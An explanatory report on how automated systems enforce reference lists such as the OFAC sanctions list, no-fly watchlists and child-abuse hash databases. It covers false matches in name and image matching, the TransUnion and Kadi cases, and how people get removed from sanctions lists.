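# Governance of the reference lists that automated enforcement systems act upon

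## What are these lists, and what do automated systems do with them?

A reference list is a stored set of names, files, words or web addresses that a computer system uses to check whatever passes through it. When something matches an item on the list (an entry), the system reports the match and a consequence follows. For example, a bank freezes a payment, an airline withholds a boarding pass, a website refuses an upload, or a chatbot declines to answer.

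The organisation that compiles a list is usually not the one that acts on it. The list keeper decides which entries to add and remove. The enforcer checks for matches and acts on them, usually without having seen the evidence behind any entry. The listed party is the person, organisation or author of content that an entry is about. They may have no dealings with the list keeper, and may first hear of the list when a payment fails or an account closes.

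### From nomination to complaint

Suppose a furniture importer in Ohio wires $40,000 to a supplier abroad, and someone else uploads a photograph to an American image-hosting site. The payment and the photograph are checked through much the same steps, and most of the work behind each check was done long before the payment or the upload.

Someone first has to nominate an entry. The importer's bank checks payments against the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (the SDN List). The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions, keeps this list. OFAC's investigators look for targets that fit current US policy and rate the likely impact of each listing as low, moderate or high, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's audit *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024). Companies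 supply most of the material considered for abuse-image lists. Once they become aware of child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 61.8 million images, videos and other files in that year's company reports.

The next step is deciding whether to list the target. OFAC's investigators need "reason to believe" that the target meets the inclusion criteria, the written standard for a listing. This is a much lower bar than a criminal conviction requires. They set out the evidence in a memorandum, which OFAC's managers and lawyers review, then usually the Justice and State Departments. In most cases OFAC's director signs. The Treasury Office of Inspector General examined 81 such decisions from 2017 and 2018. Of these, 44 ended in a listing and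 25 did not, and in the other 12 OFAC reconsidered whether to remove someone. The auditors judged the approvals proper but found several files without the required signatures, documents or record of review.

The question for a photograph is narrower, namely whether it shows the sexual abuse of a child. NCMEC's analysts look at an image or video at least three times before adding it to the list they share with companies. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a charity that finds such material and gets it removed. Its human assessors grade every item and a separate team checks their grading, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. Other lists of images can hold entries that nobody has checked. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, distinguishes in its *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* between "verified" entries, which someone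 had determined to be intimate image abuse by the time they entered the database, and "unverified" ones.

OFAC publishes the whole list on its download page, *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, as XML and CSV files that anyone can download and a bank's software can read directly. OFAC updates the list "frequently and at irregular intervals", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), so banks that enforce it have to keep downloading it.

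Nobody can send out abuse images in that way, so companies receive hashes of them instead. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The same file always produces the same string, but nobody is supposed to be able to rebuild the picture from it, so a company can recognise a known image without holding a copy. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) compares a database of hashes to a library's register of books. Perceptual hashes are designed to be similar for images that look alike, so a system can recognise a copy that someone has resized or saved in another format. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, and the IWF had 3,224,085 hashes, to which 54 of its member organisations subscribed.

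A bank's software compares the names on a wire transfer with those on the SDN List and reports any whose similarity reaches a set threshold. US bank regulators let each bank choose the threshold. In the *Office of Foreign Assets Control* chapter of their examination manual (FFIEC), they ask banks to set it according to their own risk and volume of transactions, and to have a procedure for deciding whether a hit is valid or false. An image site computes a hash of each upload and looks for the same hash, or a similar one, in the list of hashes it has received.

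If the supplier's name matches and the bank judges the match valid, the bank may not send the money back. It must put the funds into a separate, interest-bearing account from which only OFAC can authorise withdrawals, and report this within 10 business days, according to OFAC's *How does a financial institution block an account or a funds transfer?* (2002, last updated October 2026). After a match, the image site removes the photograph and reports it to NCMEC, which makes its reports available to the police. A match can therefore lead to a criminal inquiry into the person who uploaded the file.

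The last step is redress, which is any procedure by which an affected person can have a match or an entry reviewed and corrected. If the supplier is the listed party, the importer's $40,000 stays blocked until OFAC removes the entry (delisting), the government ends the sanctions programme, or OFAC grants a licence to release the money. If the bank has confused two people with similar names, the release may still be delayed. A commenter on OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024) questioned whether the office had the authority to make a bank ask permission before releasing funds it had blocked by mistake.

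The uploader of the photograph has less information, because the list is not public. Complaints go to the site, whose staff can look at the upload but normally have no copy of the picture the entry was made from to compare it with.

### Four families of list

Sanctions lists are the oldest and most formal of the four families. Governments and the United Nations compile these lists of people, companies, other organisations and ships for foreign policy and security reasons. Being listed does not always mean having all property frozen. For example, OFAC's Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List prohibits specified kinds of dealings with listed Russian companies but leaves their other property unrestricted.

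No-fly lists and travel watchlists determine who may board an aircraft and who must first be searched more closely. In the United States, airlines once did the checking. The Transportation Security Administration's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), a federal rule, moved it to the agency itself. The agency receives passengers' details, compares them with the No Fly and Selectee parts of the government's terrorist watchlist, and tells the airline whether it may print a boarding pass, which is all the airline needs to know.

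Shared hash databases let online platforms recognise files that someone has already identified. The main database for terrorist content belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body whose members contribute and label the hashes. Its inclusion criteria initially covered material from organisations on the UN sanctions list, so one kind of list determined what went into another. NCMEC and the IWF run similar databases for child abuse material. The IWF also supplies lists of web addresses, keywords and non-photographic imagery, which it describes in *Our Dynamic Lists*. Ofcom names StopNCII as the leading database for intimate images shared without consent.

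The blocklists built into AI systems are a looser group. They hold words, phrases, names or addresses, and a developer's software may check training data, users' requests or the model's answers against them. Many are private to one company, but some companies have begun to share them. Companies in Lantern, a programme for exchanging warning signs of child exploitation, shared 32,729 keywords and generative AI prompts in 2025, along with 369,230 hashes and 574,702 web addresses, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Training data is already checked on a large scale. In 2025, Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in training datasets. None of the reports contained information about an offender or victim that anyone could act on.

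| List | List keeper | Must enforcers use it by law? | Public? | What a match triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions (US SDN List) | OFAC | Yes | Yes | The bank freezes or rejects the transaction and reports it to OFAC |
| No-fly and Selectee (US) | FBI; the TSA does the matching | Yes | No | No boarding pass, or extra screening |
| Terrorist content hashes | GIFCT, with entries from member companies | No | No, members only | Whatever the member's own rules provide |
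| Child abuse hashes | NCMEC, IWF and others | US and EU: no. UK: hash matching or an equivalent measure, for services the codes cover | No, participating companies only | Blocking or removal; in the US, also a report to NCMEC |
| Intimate image hashes | StopNCII and others | UK: hash matching or an equivalent measure, for services the codes cover | No, participating companies only | Blocking or removal |
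| AI blocklists | Usually the developer | Mostly the developer's choice | Rarely | A refusal, a cut-off answer, or deletion from training data |

The legal column simplifies the law. In the United States a company must report abuse material that it finds, but under *Section 2258C* of the federal criminal code it need not use NCMEC's hashes to look for any. The British codes recommend hash matching, although the IWF describes them as requiring it. A service may choose another method if it shows that the method meets the same duties, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines*. However, on 26 October 2026 Ofcom opened investigations into two adult services, in part over whether they had failed to use hash matching or any alternative, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running chronicle by the law firm Reed Smith.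 Three weeks later Ofcom announced tougher rules on child abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

In the European Union, scanning by communication services is voluntary, and for part of 2026 it had no legal basis. The exemption from privacy law that allows it expired on 3 April (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*). In July the EU restored the exemption until 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

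### Why use a list at all?

The plainest reason to automate checks against a list is volume. The TSA reports in *Keeping bad people off planes* (2024) that it checked more than a billion passengers in the year to June 2024, each in milliseconds. In its last fiscal year it confirmed 8,437 matches to the watchlist, including 396 to the No Fly List. Watchlist matches were fewer than one in 100,000 passengers, and human staff could not interview a billion people to find them.

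The TSA took over matching passengers against the watchlists to make it consistent, because each airline had applied the lists in its own way. One TSA manager recalls that the agency's programme, Secure Flight, identified more known or suspected terrorists in its first few months than the airlines had in the years before. The manager has an interest in presenting the programme well, but also credits better passenger data for the gain. Airlines had begun to ask for dates of birth as well as names, so uniform matching was only part of the reason for the improvement.

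A list also lets many enforcers reuse one judgement. Abuse images circulate for years. NCMEC has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over two decades, and fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique. With hashes, nobody has to review each new copy, and the company's staff need not see the picture at all. This also helps victims, and the UK government, explaining the new code on intimate images, says one purpose of the measure is to rely less on victims' repeated reports.

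Governments are also motivated by reach. A sanctions office cannot monitor every payment itself, but it can require every bank to do so. A US sanctions law firm writes in *SDN List Removal* that list-based sanctions draw most of their power from automated screening. Automated screening also gives mistakes the same reach.

### How enforcement goes wrong

A false match links a person or thing to an entry about someone or something else. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem*, an essay from an open database of sanctions targets, gives "ISIS" as a term that sets off many false alarms in screening. Isis is also a woman's first name. Similarly, a bank might freeze an American customer's savings because the customer shares a name with a man on the SDN List. The remedy is to compare other details, such as date of birth, and release the money. The entry needs no correction because it is accurate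 about the man it describes.

More accurate matching does not help a person who should not be on the list. A lawyer interviewed in *SDN List* describes how unreliable intelligence can lead to the listing of someone who has done nothing against the United States, and recalls people losing jobs and pensions after being listed. The lawyer makes a living from such cases and may well be describing the worst of them, but the problem is real. Checking a wrongly listed man's date of birth would only confirm to the bank that he is the person on the list. He has to ask OFAC to reconsider the listing, because only OFAC can remove him.

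Action can be disproportionate even when the entry and the match are correct. If a government lists a large company and freezes its property overnight, the company's customers are left with contracts that they cannot lawfully perform. Delisting the company would defeat the purpose of listing it, and more careful matching would not help. The customers need an exception, which OFAC can provide through a general licence that gives a whole class of people a limited time to wind down their dealings. OFAC issued five licences relating to companies that it listed on 6 April 2018. Enforcers can also go further than the law requires. For example, a bank that fears a penalty may refuse lawful business with anyone connected to a listed party. This is over-compliance, and it is up to the bank to correct it.

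The opposite failure is a missed match, when something on the list passes through unnoticed. A typing error or an unusual transliteration of an Arabic or Chinese name can cause one. The FFIEC warns that the SDN List may not include every variant of a name, and passes on OFAC's suggestion that banks add any new variants they discover to their own filters. A bank can also lower its threshold to catch looser resemblances, but it will then stop more people who merely have similar names. Ofcom describes the same trade-off for images and leaves open how a platform should balance it. Banks have a stronger incentive to avoid missed matches than false ones, because a missed match can bring a civil penalty of twice the transaction's value or more, while the customer bears most of the harm from a false match.

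## Why do systems flag people and files that are not on the list?

Exact matching would miss misspelt names and resized photographs, so enforcers use software that scores how similar two things are. Some people who are not on the list, and some unrelated pictures, score high enough to be flagged.

### How software compares names

Before comparing two names, the software puts them into a common form. It typically converts all letters to one case, drops accents and punctuation, and removes titles such as "Mr". Company names need extra work because the words for a company's legal form can take up most of the name. OpenSanctions gives the example of a Russian firm on the US list, "LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY PROMLOGISTIKA". The first three words are a literal translation of the Russian legal prefix, and only the last word identifies the firm. If the software kept the prefix, the entry would look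 much like any other company name beginning with those three words.

Names in other scripts have to be converted into Latin letters, and there is seldom one correct spelling. Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowels unwritten, so whoever transliterates a name has to supply them, and people make different choices. Converting Chinese names loses information, so names with different characters can look the same in Latin letters. People also change their own names. OpenSanctions gives the example of a fictional man who appears in various records as Mohammed Al-Fulan, Mo Alfolan and Mike Fuller. It no longer looks for one official form of each name and treats the variants as equally valid.

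Next, the software scores how similar the two names are. A simple measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Suppose the list contains a Yusuf Hasan, and the same man opens a bank account as Youssef Hassan. Turning "yusuf" into "youssef" takes three edits (insert an o, insert an s, and change the second u to an e). Turning "hasan" into "hassan" takes one more, so the distance is four. The longer name has 14 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 4/14, or 71%.

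Suppose another customer is named Yunus Hasan. Yunus is the Arabic form of Jonah and Yusuf the Arabic form of Joseph, so an Arabic speaker would not confuse the two. But only two letters differ, so the similarity is 1 − 2/11, or 82%, which is higher than the right man's score. The bank would flag both men at a threshold of 70% but only the wrong man at 80%.

Better software reduces this problem by using tables of known variants or comparing how names sound. Language models may do better still, although OpenSanctions prefers conventional methods for now because banks must be able to explain and audit each decision. Every method still requires someone to choose a threshold. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, a public web page for looking up names, lets users set the threshold with a slider. OFAC declines to recommend a setting and warns that using the page does not limit anyone's liability.

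A high score only starts the inquiry. OFAC publishes the steps by which a bank should judge a match. The bank first checks that the match is to one of OFAC's lists at all, since screening software often covers several agencies' lists at once. It then compares types, because a person cannot be a match for a ship. If only one of two or more names agrees, such as the surname, OFAC does not consider the match valid. That clears Yunus Hasan, once somebody looks at the alert. For anyone still in doubt, the bank compares the whole entry with what it knows about the customer. An entry may give a nationality, a passport number, former names, and a date and place of birth. A bank that lacks much of this information has to go and get it, and it should call OFAC's hotline only if several details agree. (A bank with other grounds for thinking a payment illegal must call in any case.)

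A bank normally knows its own customer's date of birth. OpenSanctions points out that for the person at the other end of a wire transfer, the bank may have only a name and perhaps a country. The same resemblance to a list entry can therefore take minutes to clear for an account holder but days for a foreign supplier.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts when very few of the people it checks are on the list. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from a real bank.

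Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 20 are on the list. Its software catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,980, or about 10,000 people. The bank's staff therefore receive about 10,019 alerts, of which 99.8% are false, even though the software correctly clears 99% of unlisted customers.

Now suppose that the bank adds dates of birth to the comparison and cuts the false rate to 0.01%. There are then about 100 false alerts and still 19 true ones. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the bank's review work falls from about 835 hours to 10, but roughly five out of six people it flags are still not on the list.

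Let *p* be the share of customers who are on the list, *s* the share of listed customers the software catches, and *f* the share of unlisted customers it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, *f* must be about as small for even half the alerts to be right. In this example, the bank would have to flag no more than one unlisted customer in about 53,000.

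True matches can be even rarer than in the example, which had 20 listed customers per million. The TSA has about eight confirmed watchlist matches per million passengers. When true matches are this rare, a reviewer who has dismissed 500 alerts in a row has good reason to expect that the next one is false too, and may look at it less closely.

### Weak aliases and cleared matches

Raising the threshold is not the only way to reduce false alerts. The list keeper can also mark the parts of an entry that are likely to cause them. OFAC's *Weak Aliases* explains how the office does this for nicknames and other vague names that listed people use. Before it issued guidance in January 2011, OFAC ran every alias on the SDN List through a program that looked for five features:

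- a short name
- digits
- common words that make up a nickname, as in "Ahmed the Tall"
- a reference to a place, as in "Ahmed the Sudanese"
- a very common prefix as one of only two words, as in "Mr. Smith"

OFAC's specialists reviewed every alias that the program flagged and decided which ones to label as weak. OFAC said it would treat new aliases the same way.

The label is part of the published entry, so software can read it. One of OFAC's example entries is for a man with two ordinary aliases and three weak ones, including "Hassan the Old". OFAC expects banks to use weak aliases to help confirm a match that arose from something else, but not to search for them. If a bank processes a forbidden payment in which a weak alias was the only sign of a listed party, OFAC will generally not fine it, as long as the bank had no other reason to know and runs a rigorous compliance programme. The payment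 is still illegal, however, and OFAC does not rule out a fine, so a cautious bank might keep searching for weak aliases anyway.

Banks can prevent repeated false alerts themselves by recording the customers they have already cleared. Without such a record, Yunus Hasan could set off the same alert with every payment. Once the bank has recorded him as cleared, the software suppresses the alert and his payments go through without delay. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* (October 2015) accepts the practice as common and legitimate.

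A clearance can outlast the facts behind it. If OFAC later lists a different man who really is named Yunus Hasan, or if the customer himself turns out to be that man, the old clearance could hide a true match. OFAC therefore suggests that banks not let an old clearance automatically suppress alerts from new or amended entries. A meaningful change in a customer's details, such as a new address or owner, should prompt a fresh review. Banks should also revise the record when the sanctions rules change, and have compliance staff oversee it. A list of cleared customers is itself a reference list that can go out of date, and each bank keeps its own, so Hasan will have to clear his name again at the next bank.

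### Matching by name alone

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows what can happen when a company compares only names. TransUnion, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sells reports about consumers to lenders, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began offering an extra product called OFAC Name Screen Alert. Software compared the consumer's first and last names with those on OFAC's list. If both matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report. It did not compare dates of birth or any other detail.

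In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The couple had chosen a colour and negotiated a price when the dealership ran a credit check. The alert on Ramirez's report read "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". Only the name matched, but a salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the copy he received left out the alert. TransUnion told him about the possible match in a separate letter, but did not include the summary of his rights that the law requires. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

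Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters from TransUnion in the first seven months of 2011. A jury found in their favour, and an appeals court approved damages of about $40 million. In June 2021, the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. It held that each person must have suffered a concrete harm of a kind that American courts have traditionally recognised to claim damages in a federal court.

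TransUnion had sent reports with the misleading alert to businesses for 1,853 members of the class. The Court compared this to defamation and found that these people could sue over the inaccurate matching. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files during the period in question. "A letter that is not sent does not harm anyone," Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. The risk that TransUnion might send the alert later was not enough for damages, although the Court accepted that an imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent the harm. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters, because there was no evidence that anyone else in the class had opened them.

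The decision was about who could sue, and it did not approve of matching by name alone. A federal appeals court had already ruled against the practice in 2010, in *Cortez v. Trans Union*. TransUnion could have avoided the false match in that case by checking its own files, which showed that the alert was about somebody else. A different appeals court, in Ramirez's case, concluded that TransUnion's later violation was wilful because *Cortez* should have made the law clear to it.

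The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the same view in its advisory opinion *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021). The law requires companies that sell reports about consumers to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", and the CFPB said that matching by name alone does not meet this standard. If a source gives only names, a company must look elsewhere for other identifying details before putting the information in someone's report.

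More than 2.4 million people in the 2010 US census had the surname Smith, and one court put the number of Americans named David Smith at over 125,000, according to the opinion's text in the Federal Register (2021). Even a full name and date of birth do not always identify one person. If those David Smiths were spread evenly over 80 years of birthdays, about four of them would share each date of birth. In 2019, the CFPB acted against a background-check company that matched criminal records using a name and either a date of birth or an address.

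The risk also differs between groups. A quarter of Hispanic Americans share 26 surnames, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans. The CFPB concluded that matching by name alone probably produces more errors for Hispanic, Asian and Black people. It inferred this from how surnames cluster, not from a count of false matches. With a sanctions list, how false matches are distributed between groups also depends on whose names are on the list.

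The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final" while the agency continues its review, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), bases the withdrawal mainly on a new policy of not issuing guidance and does not dispute the content of any of the documents. The accuracy requirement remains in the statute, and the withdrawal does not undo *Cortez*. But the requirement applies to companies that sell consumer reports, so it does not help someone whose own bank checks customers against the SDN List carelessly.

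### How software compares pictures

Ofcom gives a simplified example of a perceptual hash, a type of hash that is similar for pictures that look alike. The software converts a photograph to shades of grey, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the shade within each square, then writes a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the square is lighter or darker than the average of all 25. The digits, read row by row, form the hash, which in Ofcom's example is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

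For hashes of this kind, the distance between two pictures is the number of digits that differ. Saving the photograph at a lower quality might push one square across the average, which changes one digit. The website can allow for this by setting a threshold of, say, two digits. An entry then matches 326 different strings: the original, 25 that differ from it in one digit and 300 that differ in two.

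Only about 33.5 million strings of 25 binary digits are possible, so some different pictures are bound to share one. The functions that companies use produce longer strings, but they also compare how pictures look overall, not what they show. Ofcom points out that two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. A natural collision occurs when two unrelated pictures have the same hash and nobody has altered either one. Pictures with large plain areas are especially prone to this, and a function developed by Meta calculates a quality score that can flag them.

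Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, measured natural collisions in Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash. PhotoDNA dates from 2009, and more than 150 organisations use it to find child abuse images. Apple introduced NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to check users' iCloud photographs for such images. It dropped the plan after strong criticism, but the function is still on its devices.

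The two researchers, at KU Leuven in Belgium, used 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces from the public dataset CelebA and an equally large set of pictures without people. They hashed every picture and looked for pairs with the same NeuralHash value, or with PhotoDNA values closer than a given threshold. A higher threshold allows looser matches. Microsoft does not disclose the threshold it uses, so the researchers took two values, 150 and 175, from earlier research. They judged whether the pictures in each pair looked alike, and counted unclear cases as alike, which favors the functions.

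Neither function produced a single false match among the pictures without people. Among the unaltered faces, both did.

| Function | Faces hashed before the first false match | False matches in the whole set | Similar pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash (identical hashes) | About 70,000 | 12 | 65% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | About 131,000 | 1 | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | About 25,000 | 32 | 18% |

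For NeuralHash, 70,000 is a very small number, because its hashes have 96 binary digits. If the hashes of different pictures were spread evenly across all possible values, the first collision would come after about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or some 280 trillion. Faces are too alike for their hashes to spread that evenly. In the hashes of faces, 30 of the 96 digits leaned clearly towards 0 or 1, and many tended to change together. No digit leaned that far in the hashes of pictures without people. The researchers estimate that NeuralHash distinguishes faces about as well as an ideal hash of only 31 digits would.

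Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported their findings to Apple and Microsoft. Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results, acknowledged the problems and said it was investigating solutions. Microsoft began discussing the shortcomings. The researchers say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use.

A false match between two hashes may not lead to an accusation. Apple's engineers said that nobody would review an account until about 30 of its pictures matched, and that a person would check them before Apple made any report. Requiring so many matches makes a mistake about an account much less likely if the false matches are independent. They may not be if someone keeps hundreds of similar photographs of one child.

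The choice of test pictures limits what the results show about real use. Faces are relevant because they often appear in abuse images and in the photographs on people's phones. But CelebA consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera, more than 70% of them white, and such portraits may resemble each other more than ordinary photographs do. The researchers accept that error rates on real abuse material may be somewhat lower. They asked organisations with access to such material for help with testing, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper. The figures for missed pictures may also be too high, because the researchers counted photographs of a person in nearly the same pose as similar, and a function meant to find copies of one photograph could reasonably treat some of those as different.

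### One in 50 billion

The error rate usually quoted for PhotoDNA is far lower than these results suggest. In 2023, the European Commission told the EU's Parliament and Council that the rate of false positives was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the estimate to testimony that Hany Farid, a co-creator of PhotoDNA, gave to the US Congress in 2019. They found no explanation there of how he had arrived at it. The same number had been a goal in 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid agreed that the technology they wanted should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion.

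The effect of a false-match rate of one in 50 billion depends on whether the rate is per image or per comparison. Suppose a platform checks a billion images against a list of a million hashes. If one image in 50 billion causes a false match, the platform should expect 0.02 false matches, which in practice means none. But checking every image against every hash takes a million billion comparisons. If one comparison in 50 billion goes wrong, the platform should expect 20,000 false matches. The wording of the 2008 goal suggests a rate per image, while the Commission's wording could mean either.

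This also affects how far the new results contradict the old claim. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA's real error rate is many orders of magnitude higher than one in 50 billion. That is right if the claimed rate is per image. If it is per comparison, the answer depends on the threshold. The 202,599 faces make about 20.5 billion pairs, so a rate of one in 50 billion would produce 0.4 false matches on average, and at least one about a third of the time. The single false match at the stricter threshold of 150 is therefore compatible with the claim, but the 32 at threshold 175 are not, since they are nearly 80 times the expected number.

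The paper's projections for larger collections also need care, because they count matches between any two pictures in the collection. The researchers estimate that among 100 million faces, 0.5% would falsely match another face at threshold 150, and 16% at threshold 175. A platform compares its users' uploads only with the entries on a list, so the risk to each upload depends on the length of the list, and doubling the list doubles the expected number of false matches.

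The researchers also cite Meta's reported false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, which they consider in line with their own estimates. But a rate based on appeals presumably measures mistakes as a share of the content that Meta acted on, not of all the pictures it checked, so the two numbers could be similar by coincidence. A rate based on appeals also leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

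## How does someone get on and off a sanctions list?

Only the keeper of a sanctions list can remove someone from it, and each keeper has its own procedure. A person may be on several lists, and being removed from one does not remove them from the others.

The table compares four of them: the US SDN List, the United Nations list for Islamic State (ISIL) and Al-Qaida, the European Union's own lists, and the UK Sanctions List.

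| | US | UN | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a name | OFAC's investigators or the State Department | Any member state | A member state or the EU's foreign policy chief | Government officials |
| Who decides | Usually OFAC's director | A committee of the 15 Security Council members, by consensus | The 27 governments in the Council, unanimously | A minister |
| Standard | "Reason to believe" | Association with either group | A sufficiently solid factual basis, if the person sues | Reasonable grounds to suspect |
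| Reasons given | Usually a press release; a list of unclassified sources on request | A published summary | A short published statement for each name | A short published statement for each name |
| Does the entry expire? | No | No, but names unreviewed for three years come up for review | Yes, unless the Council renews it | No, except for urgent listings |
| Ways off | Petition to OFAC; federal court | Ombudsperson, or a request by a state | Request to the Council; EU courts | Request to the minister; UK courts |

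### Adding a name

A government that wants someone added to the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list sends the committee that manages it a standard form and a statement of its case, with enough detail to identify the person. The government may ask the committee not to reveal who made the request. The inclusion criteria, which the UN Security Council (2024) restated in resolution 2734, cover people who finance or plan either group's activities, supply it with arms, recruit for it or otherwise support it. The measures are "preventative in nature" and do not depend on national criminal standards, so the committee can list someone who has never been tried in court.

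The person has no say before being listed. The committee publishes the name with a summary of its reasons, and UN staff have three working days to notify the governments concerned. Those governments must then try to tell the person about the listing, its effects and how to seek removal.

States also bargain over the criteria themselves. In 2024 the United States wanted resolution 2734 to name sexual violence as a possible ground for listing. The adopted text says such acts "may be eligible" under the existing criteria when groups use them as a tactic of terrorism. According to the UN (2024), China preferred this wording to a separate criterion, while Russia abstained and warned against diluting the list's purpose.

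The EU copies UN listings into its own law and also keeps its own lists, whose entries lapse unless the Council renews them. Its listings over Russia's war in Ukraine have run for six months at a time. The deadline forces governments to review each name, but it also lets any one of them veto renewal of the whole list. In March 2025, Hungary held up a renewal until the others agreed to drop several people.

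Britain has made listing faster. Since 2022, ministers have been able to copy a name from a US, EU, Canadian or Australian list in urgent cases without first meeting the ordinary British standard. Such a listing lapses after 56 days unless the minister extends it once or shows that the ordinary standard is met.

Britain also used to publish two overlapping lists. On 28 January 2026 it closed its asset-freeze list, leaving the Foreign Office's UK Sanctions List as the single source for designations, as the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026* explains. A separate list of Russian companies under financial and investment restrictions continues, according to Thomson Reuters' *UK sanctions*. The old search tool from OFSI, the Treasury's sanctions office, carries a warning that it covers only designations made up to the closing date. A bank whose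 software still used the old data would miss every name added since, without seeing an error message.

### Petitioning OFAC

Someone on the SDN List can ask OFAC to reconsider the listing. Since June 2026 the recommended route has been an online portal, and OFAC is moving away from e-mail petitions, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*. The portal changes how people apply but not what they have to prove, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026).

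OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* describes two grounds for removal. The first is that OFAC had no basis for the listing at the time, for example because it mistook one person for another. The second is that circumstances have changed since the listing.

Suppose OFAC listed the Ohio importer's furniture supplier because one of its directors worked for a sanctioned ministry. If the director had resigned a month before the listing, the supplier could argue the first ground, but only with evidence that existed when OFAC made the listing, such as a dated resignation letter. If the director resigned a month after the listing, the supplier would have to argue the second ground. If OFAC had listed the supplier under two executive orders, the supplier would have to defeat both, because winning on only one would leave the $40,000 blocked.

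The supplier might not know exactly what it has to answer. On request, OFAC provides a "courtesy document" that lists the unclassified sources behind its decision. The document omits classified and privileged material, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Launches New Portal for Requesting Removal from a Sanctions List* (2026). A petitioner can therefore rebut a newspaper article listed in the document, but may never learn of an informant's report that OFAC found more convincing.

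OFAC investigates again and may send questionnaires. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Procedures governing delisting from the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List* lets it refuse a meeting but requires it to give a written decision. There is no deadline for that decision. *How long does it take to be removed from the SDN list?*, on a sanctions lawyer's website, gives a practitioner's impression that the wait is usually one to three years, though some cases take only months. OFAC tells prospective petitioners that it removes people every year, but not how many apply, how many succeed or how long they wait.

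After a refusal, a petitioner can apply again, but OFAC may point to its earlier decision if the new petition contains no new argument or evidence. The petitioner can also sue. The court considers whether OFAC acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers, not whether the judge would have listed the person. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) explains that the statute does not allow damages against the agency, so a petitioner who wins is delisted but gets no compensation for the years of lost trade.

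### The Kadi cases

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, changed what European authorities have to prove. The UN committee listed him in October 2001 as a supporter of Al-Qaida. Within days, the EU copied the entry into a regulation, freezing his assets across its territory. Nobody showed him the evidence, and at the time only a government could ask the committee to remove a name.

Kadi sued in the EU courts. The EU's institutions argued that they had no choice, because the UN Charter obliges states to carry out the Security Council's decisions. They said that a European court that reviewed the freeze would be reviewing the Security Council. A lower court largely agreed in 2005.

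In September 2008 the EU Court of Justice overruled the lower court's decision in Kadi's case. The judges said they were reviewing an EU regulation, not a UN resolution, and that every EU regulation must respect fundamental rights wherever its contents come from. They accepted that warning Kadi before the freeze would have defeated its purpose, since he could have moved his money. But they found that the EU should have given him reasons afterwards and listened to his reply, and it had done neither. The court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

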